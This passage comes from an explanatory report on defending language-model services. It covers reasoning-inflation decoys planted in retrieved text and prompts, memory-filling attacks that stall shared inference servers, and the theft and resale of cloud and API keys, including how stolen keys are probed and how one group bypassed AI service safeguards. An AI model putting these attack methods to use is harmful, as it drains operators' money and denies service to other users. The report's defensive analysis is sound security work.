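Lower caps reduced the damage, but even the lowest did not remove it. About ten percentage points of each fall came from hostile requests taking the place of honest ones, not from long answers. The simulated server also handled one request at a time, whereas a real one processes many together, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to a production system and are less useful than the trend from one cap to the next. The highest cap in the simulation was only a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's maximum.

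Li and colleagues were more pessimistic. They sent ten ThinkTrap prompts per minute to a small model on four consumer graphics cards. A cap of 1,024 tokens barely helped, and even with a cap of 256 the server slowed down badly. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept it stable, and that is too short for most uses. They conclude that output caps are not a practical defence. But ten 256-token answers per minute is only about 43 tokens per second. A server that can't handle this would also struggle with a few ordinary customers, so the experiment mainly shows that a cap can't make up for a lack of capacity.

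The stronger objection to caps is that they can cut off honest users' requests. Across Liu and colleagues' ten models, a 4,000-token cap would stop many AIME problems long before the answer. In Zhu and colleagues' tests without an attack, o3 used an average of 769 tokens on the short programming tasks and 8,571 on the 2024 AIME problems. A single cap high enough for the AIME problems would allow the programming tasks more than ten times the tokens they normally use.

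It therefore makes sense to set caps by task. An assistant that answers questions about parcels rarely needs long reasoning, so a cap of 2,000 tokens, twice the upper end of the usual range in Nixon and colleagues' data, would affect few of its users. A research or programming tool needs a much higher cap, perhaps offered only to customers who ask for it and pay by the token. The operator can set the starting value from its own records, for example at the length that 99% of answers to legitimate requests for a given task stay below.

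A cap can also waste money if it counts reasoning and the answer together. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model may use up the whole allowance on reasoning, so the customer pays for an empty answer. A separate *reasoning budget* limits only the reasoning and leaves room for an answer, though that answer may be worse if the model has to stop reasoning early.

The effort setting that many APIs offer influences how much a model reasons but doesn't guarantee a limit. In a small test by Kumar and colleagues, o1 at low effort used 345 reasoning tokens normally and 4,940 under attack. At high effort it used 806 and 10,176. Under attack, the low setting used about half as many tokens as the high one, but still about 14 times as many as it did normally. Operators should use the setting to save money on ordinary requests and rely on a fixed limit for protection.

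Some applications automatically set the effort according to how difficult each request is. If that choice depends on retrieved text, a decoy in the text can push the application towards a higher effort setting. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the choice only on the user's question, which an outside attacker can't change. They did not test this, and it wouldn't help against a hostile user, because that user writes the question.

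### Quotas in requests and in tokens

A cap limits one request, while a quota limits an account over a period of time. The simplest quota counts requests, but the same number of requests can require very different amounts of work. Li and colleagues say commercial services typically accept about ten requests per minute from each user. At that limit, a minute's requests produce 5,000 tokens if each answer takes 500, but 1.28 million, 256 times as many, if each answer reaches 128,000. ThinkTrap was designed to exploit this gap, and a limit of ten requests per minute did not protect the test server.

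Operators publish limits that count different things. OpenAI's maximum for GPT-6 Astra applies to the tokens in a single answer. Consumer subscriptions such as ChatGPT Plus and SuperGrok instead charge a fixed fee for a set number of messages per time window, according to Liu and colleagues. A message limit is easy for users to understand, but the provider bears the cost of long answers. Customers who pay by the token cover that cost themselves, so they have less reason to waste tokens unless they are using someone else's key.

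A token quota tracks cost much more closely. At $10 per million output tokens, a $20 subscription covers two million tokens. An attacker whose prompts each draw 18,759 tokens, the ReasoningBomb average, would use these up in about 107 requests. If the account's quota is two million tokens, the attacker gets no more than the subscription paid for. An attacker can still open many accounts, but each one costs another $20.

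An operator enforcing a token quota doesn't know in advance how long each answer will be. It can reserve the full cap when a request starts and return the unused tokens when the answer finishes. An account with 100,000 tokens left and a cap of 8,000 could then have 12 requests running at once. This keeps accounts within their quotas, but it can block a customer who sends many requests with short answers. The operator can instead subtract tokens only after each answer finishes. An account can then exceed its quota by as much as the cap multiplied by the number of its requests still running, so the operator should limit that number too.

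Quotas are less suitable against hostile retrieved text, because the extra tokens count against an innocent user's quota. Someone whose assistant keeps retrieving a poisoned page could run out of tokens without knowing why. Defences that penalise accounts for long answers have the same problem. In *SHIELD*, Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier system that lowers a suspected attacker's priority and token allowance. They object that attackers can switch accounts and that blocking one user does not stop another from sending the same prompt.

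An operator should therefore record which documents accompanied each unusually long request. If the same page appears in many of them, the operator can remove it from the search results without penalising anyone. A business that rents its model can also set a spending limit on the API key as a final safeguard.

### Cleaning retrieved text

It would be better to remove a decoy before the model reads it, but decoys are hard to detect by length. OverThink's general-purpose decoy added only about 330 tokens to the input of most models. Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial and open-source guardrails, which are programs that check text for harmful content or injected instructions, and none flagged the attack. A decoy such as a Sudoku isn't harmful content, and most guardrails don't look for unnecessary work.

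They then used GPT-4o to filter the retrieved text, keeping only material relevant to the question. They tested two kinds of decoy on MuSR. A general decoy can go into any page unchanged. A tailored decoy is part of the page's subject matter, such as a calculation the text presents as necessary for understanding the rest.

Filtering failed against the general decoy. Reasoning remained about six times as long as normal and every answer was wrong, probably because the filter kept the decoy and dropped the story. Filtering worked better against the tailored decoy, cutting reasoning to 0.8 times its normal length, but accuracy fell to 30%, from 60% without an attack. The filter seems to have removed some of both the decoy and the useful information because they were so closely connected.

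Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the retrieved text, gave more consistent results. It cut reasoning to half its normal length with the general decoy and to 1.5 times that length with the tailored one, with accuracy of 50% and 40% respectively. These accuracy figures are very uncertain, because accuracy in the same test with no defence rose from 60% to 100% under attack, which is hard to explain except as chance in a small sample. MuSR is also unusually difficult, since its puzzles depend on clues scattered through a long story. A filter would probably do less harm on a simple factual question that one paragraph can answer.

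Filtering and paraphrasing both add a model call to every request that uses outside text. The extra call is easier to justify for pages that anyone can edit than for the operator's own documents. On this evidence, neither method can replace a cap, and an operator that uses either method should measure how many correct answers it loses.

### Filters that read the prompt

A *perplexity filter* uses a language model to measure how unlikely a text is and rejects text that is too unlikely. It works well against gibberish but is unlikely to stop a prompt that reads like normal language, and ReasoningBomb's training rewards the attacker's model for staying close to such language.

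Liu and colleagues tested their ReasoningBomb puzzles against a perplexity filter combined with GPT-4o, which judged whether each prompt was designed to cause excessive reasoning. The combination caught every prompt from two older attacks, AutoDoS and Engorgio, and 10% of those from OverThink, but only 0.2% of theirs. Adding a second GPT-4o check on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer raised this to 1.6%. Puzzles from the same kind of model before the attack training were almost as hard to detect, at 2.7%, because a puzzle that takes a long time to solve looks much like any other puzzle.

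Other attacks might be easier to filter. ThinkTrap builds its prompts from whatever tokens produce long answers, so many probably look strange, but Li and colleagues did not report a test with a perplexity filter. ExtendAttack's encoded letters follow a visible pattern that a simple rule could find, although Zhu and colleagues note that an attacker only has to change the brackets around the numbers to avoid it. They also expect perplexity filters to have difficulty, because most of the prompt is normal text and honest users also send formulas and foreign words. They did not test these defences.

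SHIELD tries to overcome the weakness of fixed filters by learning from attacks it misses. It checks each prompt in three stages:

1. It compares the prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks.
2. It searches the prompt for exact pieces of text from similar attacks.
3. It asks a language model to judge whether the prompt is meant to waste computation.

If a prompt gets through and produces an abnormally long answer, SHIELD tests parts of the prompt on a separate copy of the model to find the part responsible. It adds that part to the database and, if the attack is a new type, rewrites the judging model's instructions.

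Sivaroopan and colleagues compared SHIELD with a perplexity filter and a simpler language-model judge. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. On AutoDoS, whose prompts are in normal language, SHIELD scored 100, the simpler judge 87.6 and the perplexity filter 36.5. On three attacks that use partly or wholly meaningless text, SHIELD scored between 95.3 and 99.9. The perplexity filter did slightly better than SHIELD on one of these and nearly as well on the other two.

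These results are weak evidence about the attacks described above, because Sivaroopan and colleagues tested SHIELD on none of them. They also started the database with 15 examples of each attack in the test, so none of those attacks was entirely new to SHIELD. ReasoningBomb would be harder to detect because its training rewards variety, so matching one puzzle may not help SHIELD detect the next. The legitimate prompts in the test included school mathematics, programming tasks and graduate-level science questions. A stricter test would add long logic puzzles from real users, since a filter that learns to block ReasoningBomb might also block those.

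SHIELD also delays honest users. Its three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds, and an honest user's prompt has to pass all of them, which adds almost 1.8 seconds and a model call to each request. Sivaroopan and colleagues emphasise that catching an attack early avoids the slow final stage, but that saves time only on attacks. An operator could hide most of the delay by starting the answer immediately and cancelling it if the check fails, and would lose very little compute to an attack cancelled after two seconds.

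### Stopping an answer that has gone wrong

The other option is to monitor the model while it reasons and stop it when the work no longer seems useful. The simplest monitor looks for repeated phrases. Li and colleagues tested one on a larger server with eight AI processors, and the server collapsed after several tens of ThinkTrap prompts. The answers repeated the same ideas in different words, so the monitor did not detect the repetition. Checking every answer also slowed the server down before the attack had much effect. A scheduler that makes long answers take turns with other requests worked better in the same test.

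More recent monitors examine the reasoning itself. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes one that runs alongside the model, and tests it on 100 questions against OverThink and against Deadlock, an attack that keeps a model in a loop of second thoughts. Two existing detection tools reduced token use only moderately in that test. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes RADAR, which tracks how the model's attention moves between the prompt and the text it is writing. RADAR uses these patterns to tell useful reflection from excessive reflection or repetition, and intervenes when reasoning gets out of control. RADAR needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an operator that rents a model through an API can't use it. Such an operator may not even see the reasoning, and has to rely on the token count and elapsed time.

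## Stopping one user from stalling a shared model server

Caps and quotas limit what one request or account can use, but requests within those limits still share a GPU's memory. When that memory is full, new requests have to wait, even if the GPU has computing power to spare. An attacker who fills the memory can therefore stall every other customer on the same server.

### How many requests fit in memory

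For each token of an active request, every layer of the model adds key and value vectors to the KV cache. Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, gives the memory per token as

c = 2 × L × H × d × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key/value heads in each layer, d the length of each head's vectors (the head dimension) and b the number of bytes per value. The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values.

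A model with 64 layers, 8 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value needs 256 KiB of cache per token. If 40 GiB of GPU memory is left after loading the model, the cache can hold 163,840 tokens, enough for about 26 requests of the average size in Nixon and colleagues' data but only five requests of 32,768 tokens.

*Efficient LLM Serving on Hybrid Real-time and Best-effort Requests* (2025) describes how vLLM allocates memory in small blocks as each request grows. This avoids wasting memory by reserving space for the longest possible answer. The *paged* cache fits more requests, but together they can outgrow it. For example, a server might admit ten requests of 10,000 tokens each, which fill 61% of the cache. If all ten grow to 16,384 tokens, the cache is full and has no room for the next token.

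The server then *preempts* a request, pausing it and freeing its memory. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the current version by default discards the request's cache and recomputes it when there is room again, so the GPU processes the prompt and the answer so far a second time. The guide suggests that operators who see frequent preemptions give the cache more memory, spread the model over more GPUs or allow fewer requests per batch. vLLM also reports the number of preemptions, which operators can use as a warning sign.

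A busy server can be close to this limit even without an attacker. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026) simulated a server shared by four customers. At three requests per second, the server ran for half an hour without a preemption, and the median wait for the first token stayed below 0.1 seconds. At four, it looked healthy for the first five minutes, but then follow-up messages from AI agents piled up and the median wait passed 40 seconds.

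### Why long answers alone do little harm

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that attacks which only lengthen answers mostly fail against servers with continuous batching. A long answer occupies one place in the batch, while other requests continue to use the remaining places. They estimate that it delays another user's first token by at most the time needed to process the attacker's prompt, divided by the number of places. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to process, the delay is at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer gets. The estimate assumes that the server has free memory and isn't overloaded.

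Their first test supports this. Between half and three quarters of the requests to one GPU came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes models repeat themselves. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and the time between tokens rose by about 7%.

Once memory runs short, long answers delay other users' requests. In the study's main experiment, ExtendAttack alone caused hundreds of preemptions on one model and raised the average wait for the first token from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds.

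### From idle to thrashing

Wang, Fan and colleagues distinguish three states of a server. An *idle* server has enough free memory to admit new requests, though it may already be processing others. In a *saturated* server, the request at the front of the waiting queue needs more memory than is free. vLLM's default scheduler admits requests strictly in order of arrival, so smaller requests behind it wait even if they would fit. This is called head-of-line blocking. *Queuing for Inference* (2026) also describes it as a weakness of first-come, first-served scheduling. A *thrashing* server keeps preempting requests and recomputing their caches.

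The Fill and Squeeze attack fills the cache with long answers, then uses shorter ones to keep pushing it over the limit. Near the limit, a few extra tokens can trigger a preemption, after which the server may have to recompute thousands of tokens. vLLM preempts the newest requests first, so the attacker pauses when the cache is full to keep its own requests from being preempted.

An attacker can't see the server's memory but can estimate how much is in use from how fast the server answers. The fuller the cache, the longer the gap between tokens, because the GPU has more to read at each step. With 16 simultaneous requests, memory use accounted for 98% of the variation in this gap, compared with 65% for a single request. A small prediction program trained on the same model and type of GPU picked the correct range of memory use, out of ten, 87% of the time.

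The main experiment used one of the test machine's eight Nvidia L40S GPUs, each with 48 GB of memory. It ran three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on vLLM 0.11.2 with default scheduling, while simulated users sent short instructions at random intervals. The table shows the average wait for the first token and the attacker's cost per run, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack alone | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
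|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s, $0.92 | 11.05 s, $0.75 | 35.95 s, $0.42 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s, $0.68 | 97.83 s, $0.67 | 104.50 s, $0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s, $0.85 | 5.31 s, $0.95 | 16.08 s, $0.86 |

Some requests were delayed far more than others. On Qwen3-8B with ordinary prompts, the average wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more. Answers already under way also slowed, from 35 to 194 milliseconds per token. The costs are low partly because the study assumes cheap models, with example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs 20 times as much for input and 33 times as much for output.

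On the DeepSeek model, timing the attack added little to what ExtendAttack achieved alone. The same was true in some tests on SGLang, another open-source model server, where LoopLLM raised the average wait on Gemma3-12B to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so in the example above, 40 requests with long output limits could fill the whole cache before the server generates any output. Operators should therefore worry about any attack that fills memory, whether or not it relies on timing.

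### How far the results carry over

The results apply most directly to an operator that runs an open model on one or a few GPUs with default settings. Fill and Squeeze relies on all customers sharing a cache without individual memory quotas, on the server admitting requests strictly in order of arrival, and on the attacker being able to see the timing of each token. The attacker also needs to train the prediction program on a matching system, which is hard to obtain if the model is closed.

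Bigger systems are harder to fill. When Wang, Fan and colleagues spread the model over eight GPUs, an attack of the same strength failed, though a stronger and more expensive one might have worked. The attack also failed against Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to write shorter answers and which they ran with an 8,192-token limit.

Their only evidence from a commercial service concerns the timing signal. To avoid disrupting the service, they observed it without attacking it. It ran a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H20 GPUs for each copy. The prediction program was right 77% of the time with one copy and 68% when a gateway alternated between two. Memory use in the two-copy test never rose above 63%, so the test shows little about a nearly full cache. A large provider may run many copies, and an attacker would have to fill many caches or keep reaching the same one. Gateways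 that send a conversation back to the machine holding its cache would make it easier to keep reaching the same one.

It is also unclear how close large services normally are to saturation. *ELIS* (2025) found that a model with 13 billion parameters on an A100 GPU began preempting only at 120 simultaneous requests. It judged preemption unlikely at Samsung SDS, whose internal service received fewer than three requests per second. AI agents need far more memory per request. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents with prompts averaging 96,000 tokens. In that simulation, 18 agents needed 122% of the cache on a pair of H100 GPUs. The attack is therefore plausible against a busy commercial service for agents, but these studies have not shown that it works there.

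### What the defences protect and cost

The Fill and Squeeze paper showed that extra GPUs can stop the attack, but it did not test the other defences it recommends. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary overload or from one customer sending too many requests.

| Defence | What it protects | Cost in throughput | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory quota per customer | Cache space for other customers | Unused memory when few customers are active | None for Fill and Squeeze |
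| Fair scheduling by tokens served | Each customer's turn in the queue | Almost none in one test; more when customers reuse cached text | Steady response times beside a customer that floods the server |
| Limit on concurrent long requests | Cache space and short requests | Unused capacity at quiet times | None for Fill and Squeeze |
| Reserved capacity | Customers with a reservation | Idle GPUs unless others can borrow them | Under 1.2 s at the 99th percentile, compared with over 19 s |
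| Less revealing timing | Information about memory use | Little GPU time, but text arrives less promptly | None for Fill and Squeeze |

### Quotas on memory and long requests

A memory quota prevents one customer from filling the cache, which Fill and Squeeze needs in order to work. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the attack's shorter prompts alone caused no preemptions and no extra wait for the first token. But vLLM and SGLang treat the cache as a single pool and have no setting to divide it fairly between classes of customers, according to *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (2026). *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a quota system with limits for the whole server, each department and each user session.

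In the example with room for 163,840 tokens, a quota of 20% gives each customer 32,768. An attacker then needs five accounts to fill the cache, so the operator should apply the quota to a verified person or company rather than to each API key. But if only one customer is active, 80% of the cache stays empty. A quota of 10% would force the attacker to open ten accounts, but it would exclude every request longer than 16,384 tokens.

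An operator could let users borrow unused memory and preempt their requests when others need it. Wang, Fan and colleagues suggest a related change, preempting the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. This would interrupt the attacker's long requests more often, but also those of honest users with long documents.

Limiting concurrent long requests is simpler, because a gateway can do it without access to the server's memory. For instance, the gateway could classify a request as long if its prompt and output cap add up to more than 16,000 tokens, and allow each account one long request at a time. An attacker can send many requests just below that threshold, so each account also needs a limit on its total tokens. vLLM's batch size limit can't replace these per-account limits, because it counts all customers' requests together.

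Separate servers for long requests would also help ordinary users. Lee and colleagues ran equal numbers of jobs with 16,000-token and 176,000-token prompts on the same GPUs. Relative to a fair share of the server, the short jobs slowed down 19% to 24% more than the long ones. But dividing GPUs can make delays worse if the operator misjudges demand. In another test, they divided eight GPUs between reading prompts and writing answers. With five GPUs for prompts and three for answers, a strict division cut the 99th-percentile slowdown from 4.9-fold to 2.9-fold. With four for each, the slowdown rose to 5.9-fold because prompts had to queue.

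### Fair scheduling by tokens served

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), a scheduler that keeps a running total of the tokens served to each customer. In the paper's tests, an output token counted twice as much as an input token. When the server has room, VTC takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest total. When a customer returns after a pause, VTC raises their total to the level of the other waiting customers, so nobody can build up priority while idle and then use it to flood the server.

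In a test with a small Llama 2 model, one customer's response time hardly changed while another gradually increased its requests to more than half the server's capacity. Sheng and colleagues also replayed chatbot traffic as if it came from 27 customers. The server processed 779 tokens per second with VTC and 777 with first-come, first-served scheduling. A limit of five requests per minute divided the service more evenly but cut throughput to 340 tokens per second, because it rejected requests that the GPU could have processed.

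VTC's mathematical guarantee is looser than these results suggest. For any two customers who always have requests waiting, the difference in service is at most

2 × max(w × P, v × M)

where w and v are the weights of input and output tokens, P is the longest permitted prompt and M is the number of tokens the batch can hold. With M at 163,840 and an output weight of 2, the limit is equivalent to 327,680 output tokens, or twice the capacity of the cache. One customer can therefore get well ahead for a while, although the gap can't keep growing. VTC also never interrupts a running request for the sake of fairness, so an attacker who fills the cache at a quiet moment keeps it until those answers end. And it divides the server between accounts. An attacker with 20 busy accounts, competing with five busy customers who have one each, gets about 80% of the service.

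Token totals don't measure all of the work either. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few long requests and many short ones can use the GPU very differently even when their token totals are equal. Its scheduler also predicts delay and GPU use, and reached up to 1.3 times VTC's throughput. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) notes that VTC doesn't consider whether cached text can be reused, so fairness may reduce throughput more in applications where many requests begin the same way.

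Duru, a scheduler for agents designed by Lee and colleagues, compares each agent's progress with the progress it would have made under equal sharing. It gives priority to the agents furthest behind and skips requests that don't fit, so a large request at the front no longer blocks smaller ones. In tests on 15 combinations of models, workloads and hardware where agents needed more memory than the cache had, Duru reduced the slowdown at the 99th percentile by an average of 44.4% and kept throughput between 91.8% and 127.4% of the baseline's. Fairness got worse in one combination because long prompts still slowed the answers running beside them. The workloads came from ordinary coding agents, but an attacker might exploit the skipping by filling every gap with small requests.

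Operators can also enforce fairness before requests reach the model server. llm-d, open-source software that distributes requests among model servers, can keep a separate queue for each customer and take one request from each in turn. In a benchmark by Red Hat (2026), which sells a product that includes llm-d, a customer that sent a surge of requests had much longer delays than the other two. But a customer whose answers are ten times as long still gets about ten times as many tokens. The operator has to configure this protection, because the default is still effectively first-come, first-served, according to llm-d's description of version 0.8.

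### Reserved capacity

Lee and colleagues surveyed the levels of separation between customers that cloud companies sell. A customer with dedicated GPUs shares no cache with an attacker but pays for the GPUs even when they are idle. Other services guarantee throughput or give priority on shared machines. Priority costs less to provide than dedicated GPUs but protects less, because after admitting a request, the server can still put it in the same batch as an attacker's.

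Cunningham proposes *token pools*, which combine reservations with borrowing. Each customer has an allowance of tokens per second, cache memory and simultaneous requests. Before admitting a request, the gateway checks, among other things, that the prompt plus the longest allowed answer fits the customer's remaining token allowance. Customers with a guarantee keep their share, while others use what is left and lose it first when demand rises. In an overload test with vLLM, 99th-percentile latency for guaranteed customers stayed below 1.2 seconds, compared with more than 19 seconds when the gateway admitted everything. Borrowing keeps most of the spare capacity in use, but lower-priority customers, who may include all free users, absorb the overload.

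### Hiding the server's timing

An operator can make memory use harder to estimate by releasing output in larger pieces or at regular intervals. This takes little GPU time but makes a chatbot feel less responsive. It also leaves another timing leak open. Many servers reuse cached text across customers, so a fast first token can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving each customer a separate cache closed this leak but increased first-token time by 50% on one large model and 118% on another. Sharing only text that a detector judged harmless reduced these increases to 12% and 34%. Neither measure hides total memory use.

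Wang, Fan and colleagues expect buffered output to make Fill and Squeeze less efficient, but they did not measure the effect. Their test of an attacker who sent only long requests, without responding to the server's state, gives a rough idea. The average wait for the first token on Qwen3-8B rose to 3.6 seconds under that attack, compared with 12.1 seconds under the full attack. Hiding the timing would probably shorten the delay considerably, but users would still wait more than 20 times as long as normal.

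## Protecting API keys and cloud accounts from theft and resale

The caps, quotas and schedulers described so far apply to an account regardless of who is using it. An attacker who copies a key can use the account up to the owner's limits, and the owner gets the bill. Since 2024, LLMjacking has grown from a few incidents into a trade in which some groups steal access to models and others sell it.

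### How attackers find and test keys

Someone who steals a model provider's API key can usually only run models at the owner's expense. With a stolen cloud access key, the thief can do whatever the key's permissions allow, which may include turning on paid models and creating new users. Most published cases involve Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Bedrock, its service for renting models from several companies.

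Many keys leak by accident, for example when a developer writes one into a program and publishes the code. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, found 64,024 different AWS key pairs in public code histories, datasets, build logs and similar places, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*. Only 10,616 were complete, but 88% of those still worked, and hundreds had full administrator rights. Some had leaked as early as 2022. These totals don't show how many keys gave access to AI models. Attackers also take keys from AI gateways or trick staff into handing them over.

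Attackers can find leaked keys within minutes. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes how researchers at Entro Labs deliberately posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Attackers began probing the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case (GBHackers, 2025).

Bots that collect keys directly from badly configured servers can be faster still. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that offered files of AWS credentials rigged to raise an alarm when anyone used them. Over six days, one attacker posing as various AI companies' web crawlers took 53 of these credentials. The attacker's script tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of taking it.

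Testing a key costs almost nothing. O RLY CYBER (2026), summarising research by Datadog Security Labs, describes tools that confirm a key works, list the models it can reach in each region, and send a tiny prompt with the answer capped at four tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, four output tokens cost two hundredths of a cent, which is too little to trigger a spending alarm. Some of the tools also look up the account's credit to judge what the key is worth.

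*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published by the cloud-security company Sysdig in May 2024, described the attack that gave LLMjacking its name. The attackers took cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. Their script could check keys for ten AI services. To test a key on Bedrock, it sent a request with an impossible answer length. An error about the length, rather than an "access denied" error, meant that the key had access to the model. The attackers also checked whether the owner was logging prompts and answers.

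### Turning on models and keeping access

In 2024, Bedrock customers had to request access to a model before using it. Brucato called this a speed bump rather than a security measure, because approval was quick and sometimes automatic. Attackers soon made the requests themselves. Wiz describes a September 2024 campaign in which they submitted made-up business reasons for needing a model.

The most recent large collection of cases is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several of those incidents, the attackers were the first to activate the model services.

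Stealing access to AI models can take only a few steps, as FortiGuard Labs, the research group of the security company Fortinet, showed in a case it published in September 2026. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces the report. The intruder obtained a leaked AWS key that had administrator rights and no expiry date, created a new user, and subscribed to one or more models through AWS Marketplace, where Amazon sells outside suppliers' products. The intruder then began sending prompts, and AWS charged the victim's account.

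The new user still works after the owner disables the leaked key. Attackers in such cases typically also create a Bedrock API key, a separate type of credential that an owner would miss by checking only ordinary AWS access keys. Trend Micro explains how to list Bedrock API keys and shows an example that remains valid for a year.

Other intruders spread their activity over many identities. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intruder who used a language model to write malicious code and gained administrator access in under ten minutes. The intruder then moved through 19 AWS identities before using the victim's models. In one of the Google cases, the attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the abuse had cost.

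### The resale market

Thieves who sell access to AI models put a *reverse proxy* between the buyers and the models, because a buyer who was given the key could copy or resell it. The proxy forwards buyers' prompts using one of the stolen keys and returns the answers. The buyers never see the keys, and the seller can replace one that stops working without interrupting the service. Brucato found signs of one such program, OAI Reverse Proxy, in the 2024 attack. People can also use this open-source software with their own keys, so its presence suggested resale but didn't prove it.

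Demand came partly from people who wanted cheap or unrestricted chatbots. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold rise in observed model requests during July 2024. Most of the prompts were for role-play, according to CyberInsider, and some users were in countries such as Russia, where the big AI companies had restricted access.

Microsoft sued a resale network that it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members used customers' credentials collected from public sources to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and bypassed the services' safeguards. They then sold the access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied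 them; and users, who made the images.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website central to the operation. In an amended complaint in early 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. Its evidence that the action worked is largely the group's reaction. Members speculated about the case in their chat channels, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. The seizure may well have disrupted this group, but the trade continued.

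By the following winter, resellers were also looking for models they could use without a stolen key. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes 35,000 attack sessions captured between December 2025 and January 2026 by honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do. Bots first searched the internet for model servers that required no login. Two to eight hours later on average, computers linked to a site called silver.inc tested what the servers could do. The site sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, took cryptocurrency and PayPal, and advertised on Discord and Telegram.

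The 35,000 sessions were attempts against decoys, so the figure doesn't measure victims or successful thefts. Nor did they all come from silver.inc. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group, which was looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other internal systems. Operation Bizarre Bazaar still shows that key management alone isn't enough, because an unprotected server has no key to revoke.

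The Google report describes a further division of labour, in which some groups specialise in breaking in and others run "LLM Mixers", proxies that pool stolen access and resell it (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that a reseller called Jet Night charges roughly $60 a month for unlimited use, and that Google suspects its access comes from stolen keys. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, $60 pays for 1.2 million output tokens, so a seller who paid for tokens instead of using stolen keys would lose money on heavy users.

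### What a theft costs, and who pays

The best-known figure for the cost of LLMjacking, over $46,000 a day, is an estimate of what an attacker could spend. It does not come from a victim's bill. Brucato assumed that the attacker used Claude 2 at Bedrock's full initial quota of 500,000 tokens per minute in each of four regions. The average of the input and output prices was $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, so the daily cost was

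500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This is the worst case for those quotas and that mix of tokens. Averaging the two prices assumes that half the tokens are output. Output made up less than 7% of the tokens in the commercial traffic that Nixon and colleagues analysed, and the cost with that mix would have been about $26,000. However, the same volume split evenly between input and output would cost $86,400 a day at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

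Actual bills have since exceeded the estimate. In the Google cases, some organisations incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some reached a total of $1 million before anyone cut off the access. In one case, the attackers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or more than 17 a second. These incidents were serious enough for the victims to call in investigators, so the typical theft probably costs less.

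The account holder is billed first for unauthorised use. Cloud contracts usually make the customer responsible for activity in its account, even if it did not authorise it, unless the host was at fault. A host may waive fraudulent charges, but an operator shouldn't count on it. The operator should check its contracts in advance for who pays for unauthorised use and how quickly it has to be reported. An operator that issues keys to its own customers needs a similar rule, because if a thief copies a customer's key, the operator still owes the host or model provider for the tokens, whether or not it can recover the money from the customer.

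The owner of a stolen account may lose service as well as money. Brucato points out that an attacker who uses up the account's quota also locks out the owner's own applications. A model provider might also suspend the account because of what buyers of the stolen access generate.

### Why stolen access looks normal

When a program calls a model, the cloud provider checks that the credentials are genuine and have permission to make the call. A stolen key passes both checks. The thief also uses the same programming interface as the owner and requests the same thing, a model's answer. As with denial-of-service floods, a rise in traffic alone doesn't show whether the use is legitimate.

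The signs of theft are therefore mostly in the context. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a case that the security company Darktrace flagged in June 2026. An AWS user whose activity had mostly come from Amazon's own IP addresses began acting from one in Vietnam. The user tried to look up the account's email-sending quota, which it had not done for at least three months, then tried and failed to list and call Bedrock models, and finally tried to create a new user. A developer abroad might do any one of these things, but is unlikely to do all of them in a row.

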